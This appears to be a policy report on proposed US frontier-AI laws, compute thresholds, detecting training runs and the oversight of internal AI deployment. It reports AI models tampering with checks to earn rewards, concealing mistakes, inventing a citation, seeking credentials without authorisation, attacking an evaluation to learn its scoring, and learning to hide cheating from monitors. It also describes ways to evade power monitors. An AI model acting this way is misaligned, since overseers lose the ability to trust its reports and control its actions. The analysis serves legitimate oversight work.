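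The senators designed the programme partly to find out what permanent regulation should look like. The Energy Secretary would use its results to write a plan for Congress. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, that plan would have to analyse behaviours such as self-replication and scheming, and recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to outline automated and continuous monitoring. Running the programme first makes sense if nobody knows yet which tests are worth requiring, but it would delay the permanent rules while models are changing quickly.

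### The SAFE AI draft

Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules.

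The provisions described so far resemble those of the FRONTIER Act, but the draft reportedly goes further by placing government evaluators inside companies and allowing limits on the growth of capabilities. An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside the developer with continuing access, could notice a skipped review the week it happened, while an annual auditor might find it a year later, if the records survived.

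A limit on capabilities would require even more information. The regulator would have to know how capable a model was during training, because a test at release would come too late to stop the developer from passing the limit. The developer would also have a reason to choose tests on which its model looked weak, which would be harder to do with government evaluators inside the company.

The table compares the main bills. The entries for MONITOR and SAFE AI are shorter because Congress has had those proposals for only a few weeks.

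| Proposal | Who it covers | What developers would reveal | Who examines | What government could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | At release: transparency report. Internal use: quarterly risk summary from large developers. Training: no advance notice, but IVOs can see records at very large developers | Private auditors and licensed IVOs | Development, internal use or release, through temporary emergency orders | In House committee; Trahan has revised it |
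| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Before release: the model, for evaluation | New regulator in Commerce | Any release it has not approved | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports; reportedly, day-to-day work seen by evaluators inside the company | New regulator in Commerce | Dangerous models; reportedly, growth in capabilities | House discussion draft |
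| S. 2938 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute | Before release: the model for testing, including training data and weights | Energy Department, with some outside evaluators | Deployment by a developer that does not comply | Senate bill from September 2025 |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | Before release: the model, information on its training and safety tests, and deployment plans | National Security Agency | Deployment, until the developer follows the agency's recommendations | In two House committees |

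### Deadlines, kill switches and company blueprints

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA a model to test, along with information about training, safety tests and plans for deployment. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range of dangers than Trump's June order covers. In general, a developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

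An exception could weaken all of this. According to MeriTalk, the developer could deploy anyway if the government missed its own deadline. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation has a similar provision. It proposes a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation was late. In a critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

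Automatic release after a fixed deadline protects developers from an agency that takes a year to act on an application. It also gives developers more reason to answer the agency's questions slowly, because slow answers use up the examiners' time instead of postponing the release, as they would under ordinary licensing. Congress could fix this by pausing the review period while the agency waits for information it has requested.

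The Institute for Security and Technology also objects to the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's blueprint. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act also uses "critical safety incident" but lists four kinds of event, including theft of weights and loss of control of a model. Its list of definitions does not explain what counts as losing control, so it is still partly unclear which incidents developers must report.

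Anthropic has also written a bill. The draft builds on a framework the company published in June, which would apply to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The rules would therefore cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has no sales, which is an improvement on the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to Commerce, while outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review them.

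The draft sets much stricter limits on when the government may intervene. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a specific near-term danger. No other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, since a letter from Commerce led it to switch off two models in June. But requiring a judge's approval would force officials to present their evidence, which Anthropic says they did not do properly in June.

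On their own, some bills would require developers to reveal very little. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A working switch is useful in an emergency, but only if someone knows the emergency is happening. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, is mainly about guidelines for organisations that need to identify and control AI agents.

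### A new agency or an office in an existing one?

Most of the serious proposals would give oversight to an existing department. The FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI would each put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, while S. 2938 would use the Department of Energy. The American AI Security Act would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review the models.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its House version covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations and would pause their development until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would give the department time to prepare, but its length would depend on how fast the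 government hires. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license AI companies the way the government licenses national banks. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, giving them a personal reason to find out what their staff were doing. The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes.

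The main advantage of using Commerce is speed, because it already has the testing centre, agreements with the leading developers and some experience with unreleased models. The Energy Department runs national laboratories whose staff are used to secret weapons work. A new agency would have to recruit people, find secure buildings and write its procedures before it could examine anything.

The main argument for a new agency is independence. White House officials were reportedly able to tell Commerce's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments, and an office in the same department would be open to the same pressure. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who receives the incident reports and licenses the IVOs. But a new agency would not automatically be independent. The president would choose the secretary of Sanders and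 Casar's proposed department, for example. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would do more for independence than creating a new agency would.

There is also a political obstacle. IAPP's *A view from DC* recalls that the White House, in a policy framework from early 2026, told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. An office inside Commerce fits that instruction better than a new department would, but the White House might still object to a regulator with its own rulemaking powers.

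### The case for disclosure and the case for licensing

Supporters of disclosure think the government doesn't yet know enough to decide which models are safe. Dean W. Ball, who drafted a model statute on transparency, accepts that ungoverned AI can amplify recklessness and malice. He would make developers more open and would rely on the common law, the court-made law that lets people sue over harm. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) adds a three-year national "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. During that time, regulators and courts could learn what goes wrong before anyone writes detailed requirements.

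Disclosure also costs less, and it can apply to very few companies. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Representative Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, praises it for covering only the few developers that build the most powerful models, not startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither proposal requires officials to predict how a new technology will behave.

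Disclosure works badly when a developer has something to hide, because the developer writes the document. The FRONTIER Act prohibits knowingly false statements in transparency reports, but it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that ran a weak test and honestly reported that it found nothing would comply with the law. Audits and IVOs are therefore very important to the bill, because without them it would mostly require companies to publish self-assessments.

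Supporters of licensing are responding to the same weakness. Under Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework, according to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a developer would have needed a licence to do business, and to get one it would have had to show that it had programmes such as risk management and testing before deployment. OpenAI also argued for licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would not let CAISI block a release.

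In remarks covered by MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argued that even well-meaning companies find it hard to keep voluntary promises, because a company that takes longer over safety risks falling behind one that does not. This is a good reason to make rules compulsory for everybody, but a weaker reason to prefer licences in particular, because a compulsory audit would also apply to every competitor. In September, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Such monitors could work under either licensing or compulsory audits.

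The stronger argument for licensing applies to irreversible harms. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help people make a pathogen, a later report or fine won't get the copies back. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, a regulator could often act after release, if it found out in time. A sensible compromise might be to require approval for open releases of the most dangerous models and rely on disclosure and embedded evaluators for the rest. But somebody would first have to identify the most dangerous models, which requires the same information that is in dispute.

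### After the November elections

Democrats will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the new House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. Ending debate in the Senate generally takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans there.

The bill would then go to Trump, who has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. In September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the override would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. An override is possible if there is another serious incident, but it would be a poor basis for planning.

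A licensing bill therefore looks unlikely to become law while Trump is president. He signed an order in June that ruled out compulsory licensing, and signing such a bill would mean reversing that position to please a Democratic Congress. Disclosure and auditing requirements have a better chance. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet that both the large developers and safety advocates already support them. The six companies that signed the September accord have promised to use outside auditors, so a legal requirement would be less of a change for them.

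State law may be harder to agree on. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan, according to the legal research group LawAI. She was willing partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos could do. None of the three leading proposals now overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The change pleases states that want to do more, including Maloy's Utah. But overriding state laws was what Obernolte and the White House most wanted from a federal law, so Democrats may have to accept some of it to get the president's signature.

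Progress was slow even before the election. Kelley reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, and that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for the committee to start amending the bill in September. In November, Trahan was instead rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement. House Democrats were also arguing over whether to set up a select panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders opposed because it would take work from their own committees.

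Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government. Even if Congress overrode a veto, it would remain unclear how well the law would work, because under the FRONTIER Act and the two main competing bills, Trump's Commerce Department would write the first rules and receive the first reports.

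## How would an agency know that a frontier model is being trained?

An agency would usually learn of a training run from the developer. The law therefore has to say what triggers the duty to report, and an agency that does not want to depend on developers' honesty also needs a way to detect unreported runs. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not require notice of training runs, but it defines a frontier developer, and a future notice requirement would probably start from that definition.

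### What sets off the duty

Lawmakers and officials have used four kinds of trigger, often in combination.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | FRONTIER Act (all tiers), S. 2938, EU AI Act | Very large runs, in principle before they start | Dangerous models that need less compute |
| Spending | FRONTIER Act (upper tiers) | Well-funded laboratories, whatever their methods | A cheap but dangerous model from a small company |
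| Revenue | FRONTIER Act (upper tiers) | Companies with substantial sales | A laboratory that sells nothing |
| Measured capability | Executive Order 14409 | Strong models, however developers trained them | Skills the tests don't cover, and models nobody has tested yet |

Compute is by far the most common way to identify a frontier training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Newsom convened, gives three reasons for using it: compute can be measured fairly authoritatively, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure. The early estimate matters most for lifecycle monitoring, because it lets a regulator ask for a risk assessment before the run begins. The burden is also small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that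 only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

Measured capability is closer to what people worry about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition moves as models improve, so nobody has to keep updating a numerical threshold. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so a capability trigger comes too late to give notice of a training run.

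The California report concludes that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. That seems right for notice of training, because a mistaken notice means some unneeded paperwork for a company, whereas a missed run could leave the agency unaware of a model for months.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is:

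operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The first run takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the 10^26 threshold. Post-training adds 6 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

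The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts post-training as well as the first run, so this finished model is a frontier model. Under a law that counted only the first run, it would be far below the threshold.

It is harder to say when the model becomes a frontier model. The total passes 10^26 operations after 5.2 × 10^25 operations of post-training, when post-training is about 87% complete. But the bill also covers a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. If the developer planned all of the post-training from the start, the agency could argue that the duty began on the first day of training. The developer could answer that its plans might have changed, and that a model becomes a frontier model only after its training has used more than 10^26 operations.

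The developer's reading affects what the agency hears about. The bill requires a report when a *frontier* model's weights are stolen. If a thief copied the weights at the end of the first run, this reading would not require a report, because the model would not yet be a frontier model. The thief could still do the remaining post-training himself.

Developers could also dispute what counts as reinforcement learning, since it uses computation both to generate the model's attempts at each task and to adjust its weights. If 4 × 10^25 of the 6 × 10^25 operations went into generating the attempts, a developer that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 6.8 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. The bill counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which supports counting both, but a regulation should make this explicit.

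Registration would not solve the timing problem. A large developer may not develop a frontier model without a current registration, but a newcomer has 90 days to register after it first qualifies as a large developer, which can happen only after it starts training a frontier model. Its first run could be well advanced, or finished, before it registered with Commerce. A simple fix would be to require notice when a developer first expects the total, including post-training, to pass the threshold. The EU's two-week notification rule works roughly this way.

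### What a compute threshold misses

Developers can build powerful models below the threshold without meaning to evade anything, since most of the methods also save money.

A developer could keep a model under a compute threshold by training it on another model's outputs. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then uses only 2 × 10^25 to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model may pick up many of the large one's skills. The FRONTIER Act adds together the compute a developer uses on "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is new, so the large model's compute probably doesn't count towards it. The company would then not have to produce a transparency report for the small model. A second company that trained on the same answers might not be a frontier developer under the Act.

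Developers can also spend more computation when people use the model, for instance by letting it work on a problem for an hour instead of a minute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold rule starts from training compute and none imposes a duty based on computation during use. It also notes that developers can stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging an existing model. The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these methods by counting both the original training run and later changes.

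Better training methods are a slower problem, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that they would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If the required compute halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would need only 10^26 in two years, and the FRONTIER Act would no longer cover it. If it halved every six months, this would take one year.

Somebody therefore has to be able to change the threshold. The European Commission can do it through a delegated act, a secondary rule that needs no new law. American drafters have kept more of this power for Congress. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and take efficiency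 into account, which is odd because the bill permits only increases.

A developer that does want to hide a training run can split it among several cloud providers, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as "compute structuring". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to breaking up bank deposits to stay below the reporting limit. Newer training methods make splitting a run easier because the separate groups of chips need to exchange data less often. By mid-2025, startups had already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though that is only a twentieth the size of the model in the example above.

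Splitting a training run among cloud providers would make it harder to notice but would not change the developer's duties under the FRONTIER Act, because the threshold applies to the model and not to each data centre. Splitting the work between companies could change which company has those duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 crosses the threshold. The second company appears to be the frontier developer, though it did less than a fifth of the training, and the first company has no duties under the Act.

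Moving a training run abroad would not exempt a company that offers the model to Americans, since the bill covers models made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. But Commerce would find it much harder to check what happened in a foreign data centre.

### Regulating the company instead

Many of these problems come from trying to define a dangerous model in advance. A law could instead cover companies that spend heavily on AI and require them to report on everything they train. The agency would then learn about an efficient model or one trained on another model's answers, and it would not need to settle whether post-training took 5 × 10^25 operations or 6 × 10^25. Accountants are also used to measuring spending. The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether a company books it as an immediate expense or spreads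 it over several years.

The California report, however, says that general developer-level thresholds seem "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". A spending test can cover a company that spends a billion dollars on harmless AI and miss a small team that builds something dangerous on a small budget. It also shows the agency which developers to watch, but not when a training run starts. Commerce already knows that OpenAI trains frontier models, but it also needs to know if OpenAI plans to begin a much larger run in June.

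The two approaches work better together. A rule could require a developer to notify the agency if it passed either the compute threshold or the spending threshold, and require any company above the spending threshold to list all its large runs, including those below 10^26. The FRONTIER Act also combines the tests, but its coverage is narrower because a company's spending matters only if it has passed the compute threshold.

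### Finding a run that nobody declared

An agency could look for training runs in cloud providers' billing records, which show who pays for the chips, how many the customer uses and for how long. The FRONTIER Act would not require providers to report these records. S. 5616, a 2024 Senate bill, would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to collect a customer's name, internet address, location and ultimate owners, and to report risky transactions. These requirements applied only to foreign customers, so a cloud provider would not have had to report an American startup renting 50,000 chips.

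If a customer splits a training run between two providers, each sees only its own part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says detection would be difficult unless providers shared information, and that work on customer checks was moving too slowly. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report it.

Monitoring chip sales is harder to avoid because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding where the chips are is harder. Epoch located facilities holding 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large, visible sites.

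Governments already control some chip exports, but some chips get past these controls. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Export licences also don't cover chips that an American company buys for use in the United States. A proposed registry of where chips are would help with both problems, and seven of the eight plans for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one.

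An agency could also detect large data centres from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because of their unusual cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Electricity records are also unreliable for finding smaller sites, and they can confuse data centres with cryptocurrency mining sites, which draw power just as steadily all day. The United States has at least 137 of these mining sites.

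These limits are less worrying for a run of this size. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, 10,000 chips would need ten months to perform the 1.08 × 10^26 operations in the example. A site with 1,000 chips would need more than eight years. A developer trying to avoid detection would have to wait years, find much more efficient methods or link many small sites together. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and 100,000 chips could finish the run in about a month.

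Sceptics worry about training spread across small, linked sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. All of these are intrusive, and a competent adversary might defeat them. Mueller's argument is much weaker against monitoring today's leading American developers, whose data centres are enormous and mostly well known. For these developers, the agency's problem is finding out what the machines inside are doing.

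### Telling training from other work

A power meter might help an agency detect training. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at that rate. When a model is answering users' questions, requests arrive at random and power use doesn't follow this regular cycle.

The beat in the power draw drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a method from sonar that follows a drifting signal. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute recording, which would mean about three a day at every site.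 An agency would need to combine recordings over a longer period before accusing anyone.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide training from their detector. Only one worked, varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result. If that held for a large run, the first stage in the example would grow from 4.8 × 10^25 operations to between 9.3 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26, so the extra compute alone could put the developer over the threshold.

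The main weakness is that all of the power data came from a simulation. In the simulated data centre, one job used 90% of the AI workload's peak power, which would make it easier to spot than a run hidden among many others. Other work could also trigger the meter, because it detects a regular pattern in power use and would respond to any similar pattern.

Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current flowing into a single chip and checks whether it matches the work the operator declared. This catches undeclared work of any kind, but it can't distinguish hidden training from a harmless undeclared job. It also relies on reference recordings of honest work, and training mixed into those recordings can keep the monitor from detecting hidden training. Nobody has yet shown that the method works across a large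 cluster.

Under other proposals, the agency would check the developer's declarations after the fact. An inspector could rerun a small part of a declared training run from a saved copy of the model and see whether the result matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If the agency later had doubts, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic.

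The meter, the current probe and the traffic recorder are still at the research stage. They also work only at sites the agency knows about. A developer could pass every check at its declared data centre while training another model elsewhere, so the agency would still need chip and cloud records to find the second site.

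## What would an agency need to see at each stage, from training to use after release?

An agency that has learned of a training run must decide whether to act. Later it will face other decisions, such as whether an update to the model needs a new review. These decisions are the best guide to what developers should report. The agency probably shouldn't ask a question if no possible answer would change what it does.

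Consider again a company that starts training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in June and releases it in December.

### Training

In January the agency can leave the training run alone, monitor it closely or, if Congress has given it emergency powers, stop it. The most useful information at that point is the company's forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Developers make such forecasts anyway, because a failed run wastes a lot of money. Engineers train several small models, plot how the error falls as compute rises, and extend the curve to the size they want. This works fairly well for average error but much less well for particular skills, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Even a poor forecast helps the agency, because it records what the company expected. If the company predicted that the model would be about as good at hacking as its last one, and a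 copy saved during training is already much better, the agency has a reason to look more closely before the run ends.

The agency can make that comparison only if the company tests saved copies often enough. If the company tests one each time the compute used doubles, the last test before the end comes at the halfway point. A four-month run at a steady pace would then go two months without a test, so testing at least once a month would be safer. Saved copies also tend to look weaker than the finished model because they have not been through post-training, so the company should report how hard its testers tried to bring out the model's skills.

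To judge how secure the model's weights are, the agency needs to know what standard of protection the company uses and how many people and automated accounts can copy them. Although the access list may change daily, the standard should change rarely, so the agency mainly needs to hear when the company relaxes it.

The agency also needs to know what would make the company pause training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the first large training run of its next model until January to help it reach its safety and security goals. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported this in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). An agency would want a written statement of those goals, how Anthropic would measure them, and who would decide whether it had met them. Without that, Anthropic could start the run in January without having met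 its goals, and no outsider would know.

ARI would require developers to state in their safety frameworks the conditions under which they would stop. If anyone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until the dispute was settled. Under this strict rule, one sceptical examiner could hold up an expensive training run for months, so the rule would need a quick way to resolve disputes.

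### Post-training

By May the company is using reinforcement learning, and the agency must decide whether to accept the company's evidence that the model behaves well enough to work with real tools. The agency can't decide this from test scores alone, because the same training may have taught the model how to do well on tests.

Much of this learning takes place in training environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model attempts a task and a program scores the result. Suppose the task is to repair some software, and the model earns a reward when all the automatic checks pass. The model can earn it by repairing the software or by tampering with the checks. If the scoring program doesn't detect the tampering, training will reinforce it.

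An agency can learn about this problem from a list of the main types of environments, without reading thousands of them. The list needs to include what each type rewards, whether it teaches a dangerous skill such as hacking, and whether it can reach systems outside the company.

Outside connections have already caused trouble. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. OpenAI's agents also had an outside connection in the Hugging Face attack, and METR reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

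Developers also hold most of the evidence of deception, because they keep the transcripts. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, made up a citation and sought credentials without authorisation, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*.

Descriptions like these are useful, but an agency would also want rates. Three hundred cases of cheating would be 3% of 10,000 attempts but only 0.003% of 10 million. The agency would also need to know whether the company had used its findings in training, and a yes-or-no answer could be more useful than many pages of test scores. If the company penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the number of alarms may fall because the model has stopped cheating or because it has learned to hide it.

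The mix of environments may change every week, too often to report each change. One report at the end of post-training would usually be enough, with an extra notice if the company adds a new kind of dangerous environment or connects one to outside systems.

### Internal deployment

In June the company's engineers start using the model, and the agency has to decide whether the company is giving it too much freedom. For that, the agency needs to know what the model can do, what staff use it for, what safeguards apply and who approved the arrangement.

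A model's permissions matter as much as its skill. A model that can only suggest code to an engineer is very different from one that can change the code for the next training run, start experiments by itself or copy its own weights. The agency could learn most of what it needs from the highest level of permission the company has granted, how many agents have it and how much of their work somebody checks.

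Internal use is the hardest stage to see from outside. A training run uses a huge number of chips in a recognisable pattern, and after release thousands of customers can notice odd behaviour. A model in internal use has no customers, and it runs on the same machines as the company's other models. Power readings that could identify a training run probably couldn't distinguish agents working for the company's engineers from agents serving paying customers. Most of the evidence is in the company's own logs.

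ARI points out that developers also have commercial reasons to keep the evidence private. Competitors would want to know how much a new model had sped up a company's research. Information is getting scarcer even for products the public can use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier laboratories are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

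Members of Congress complained about this blind spot after the agents' breakout in July. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, says that no federal agency had advance visibility into the breakout and that the most advanced systems at the largest laboratories "are not always the ones the public sees".

The scale of internal use makes supervision difficult even for the developer. Anthropic says that about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering work inside the company at any given time, Scripps News reports. If each agent took one important action an hour, they would take 720,000 a day. A person who checked one action a minute for eight hours could check 480, so checking them all would take 1,500 people. In practice, a company has to check a sample, use other software to monitor the agents,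 or both. Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. An agency would also need to know how many bad actions the monitoring misses, which a company can estimate by planting some as a test.

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on a summary of the developer's risk assessment, normally filed every three months. If the company files a summary on 1 June and gives its engineers a new model the next day, the agency might not learn about the model until September. The developer would fix this by sending a short notice when staff first get a model more capable than any it has already reported, or when it gives any model a new kind of permission. ARI goes further by counting internal use as deployment, so its proposed safety standards and government examinations would apply from the first day staff use a model.

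A reasonable objection is that a government file describing each company's strongest unreleased model, its permissions and its weakest safeguards would be very useful to spies. The agency can reduce this danger by asking companies to report permission levels in standard categories and leaving the technical details on company premises, where an examiner can read them.

### AI used to build AI

Some of the most important internal work is research on the next model. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, uses the term "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. Some observers expect this to lead to full automation, with capabilities growing quickly and people losing their ability to understand and control the systems. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

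An agency can ask for data before taking a side in the dispute. ARI argues that disclosure would help settle it, because government could see the evidence as it accumulates. ARI's other reasons for disclosure are that automated research could speed up every other danger and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows.

ARI's October disclosure proposal would give Washington more information about AI's part in developing new models, DiMolfetta reported. ARI's August blueprint had already described a detailed system for such disclosures. It borrows from the rules for public companies, which file quarterly reports and announce important events between them.

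Under the blueprint, a developer would report on the automation of its research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The main figures would be auditable, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, could only supplement these figures.

Each filing would also cover human review. ARI would ask whether people can and do step in before the AI's work goes into use, whether they have enough time and information to judge it, and whether the review process gives them real control. The developer would also have to report what share of the AI's output a person had examined. It is good to require both, because a company could truthfully say that an engineer approved every change even if the engineer approved 400 in one morning and had too little time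 to examine each one.

The compute measure depends on what counts as autonomous work, which ARI leaves to later rulemaking. Suppose an agent uses one unit of compute to choose an experiment, and the experiment uses 99. The autonomous share is 1% if only the agent's own reasoning counts, and 100% if the experiment counts too. Unless the regulator settles this first, two honest companies could report very different figures for the same work.

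### What Anthropic's 26% means

Anthropic has already published its own measure. In September 2026 it announced that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews and approves the work. Scripps News reports that Claude has some part in 90% of the company's research and development. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

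The rise is so large that it probably reflects a real change, and a constant rate of rating mistakes could not explain it. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the tasks that people led, the February figure would have been close to 10% even if Claude had led nothing. But if a company changed the rater or its instructions between two readings, some of the rise could come from that change.

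The figure also depends on what counts as a task. Suppose a company has 1,000 research tasks in February, and AI leads five of them. By August the company has added 340 small tasks that AI does alone, and nothing else has changed. AI now leads 345 of 1,340 tasks, or 26%, although it has taken over none of the tasks that people led in February. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but an agency with only the headline figure could not rule it out.

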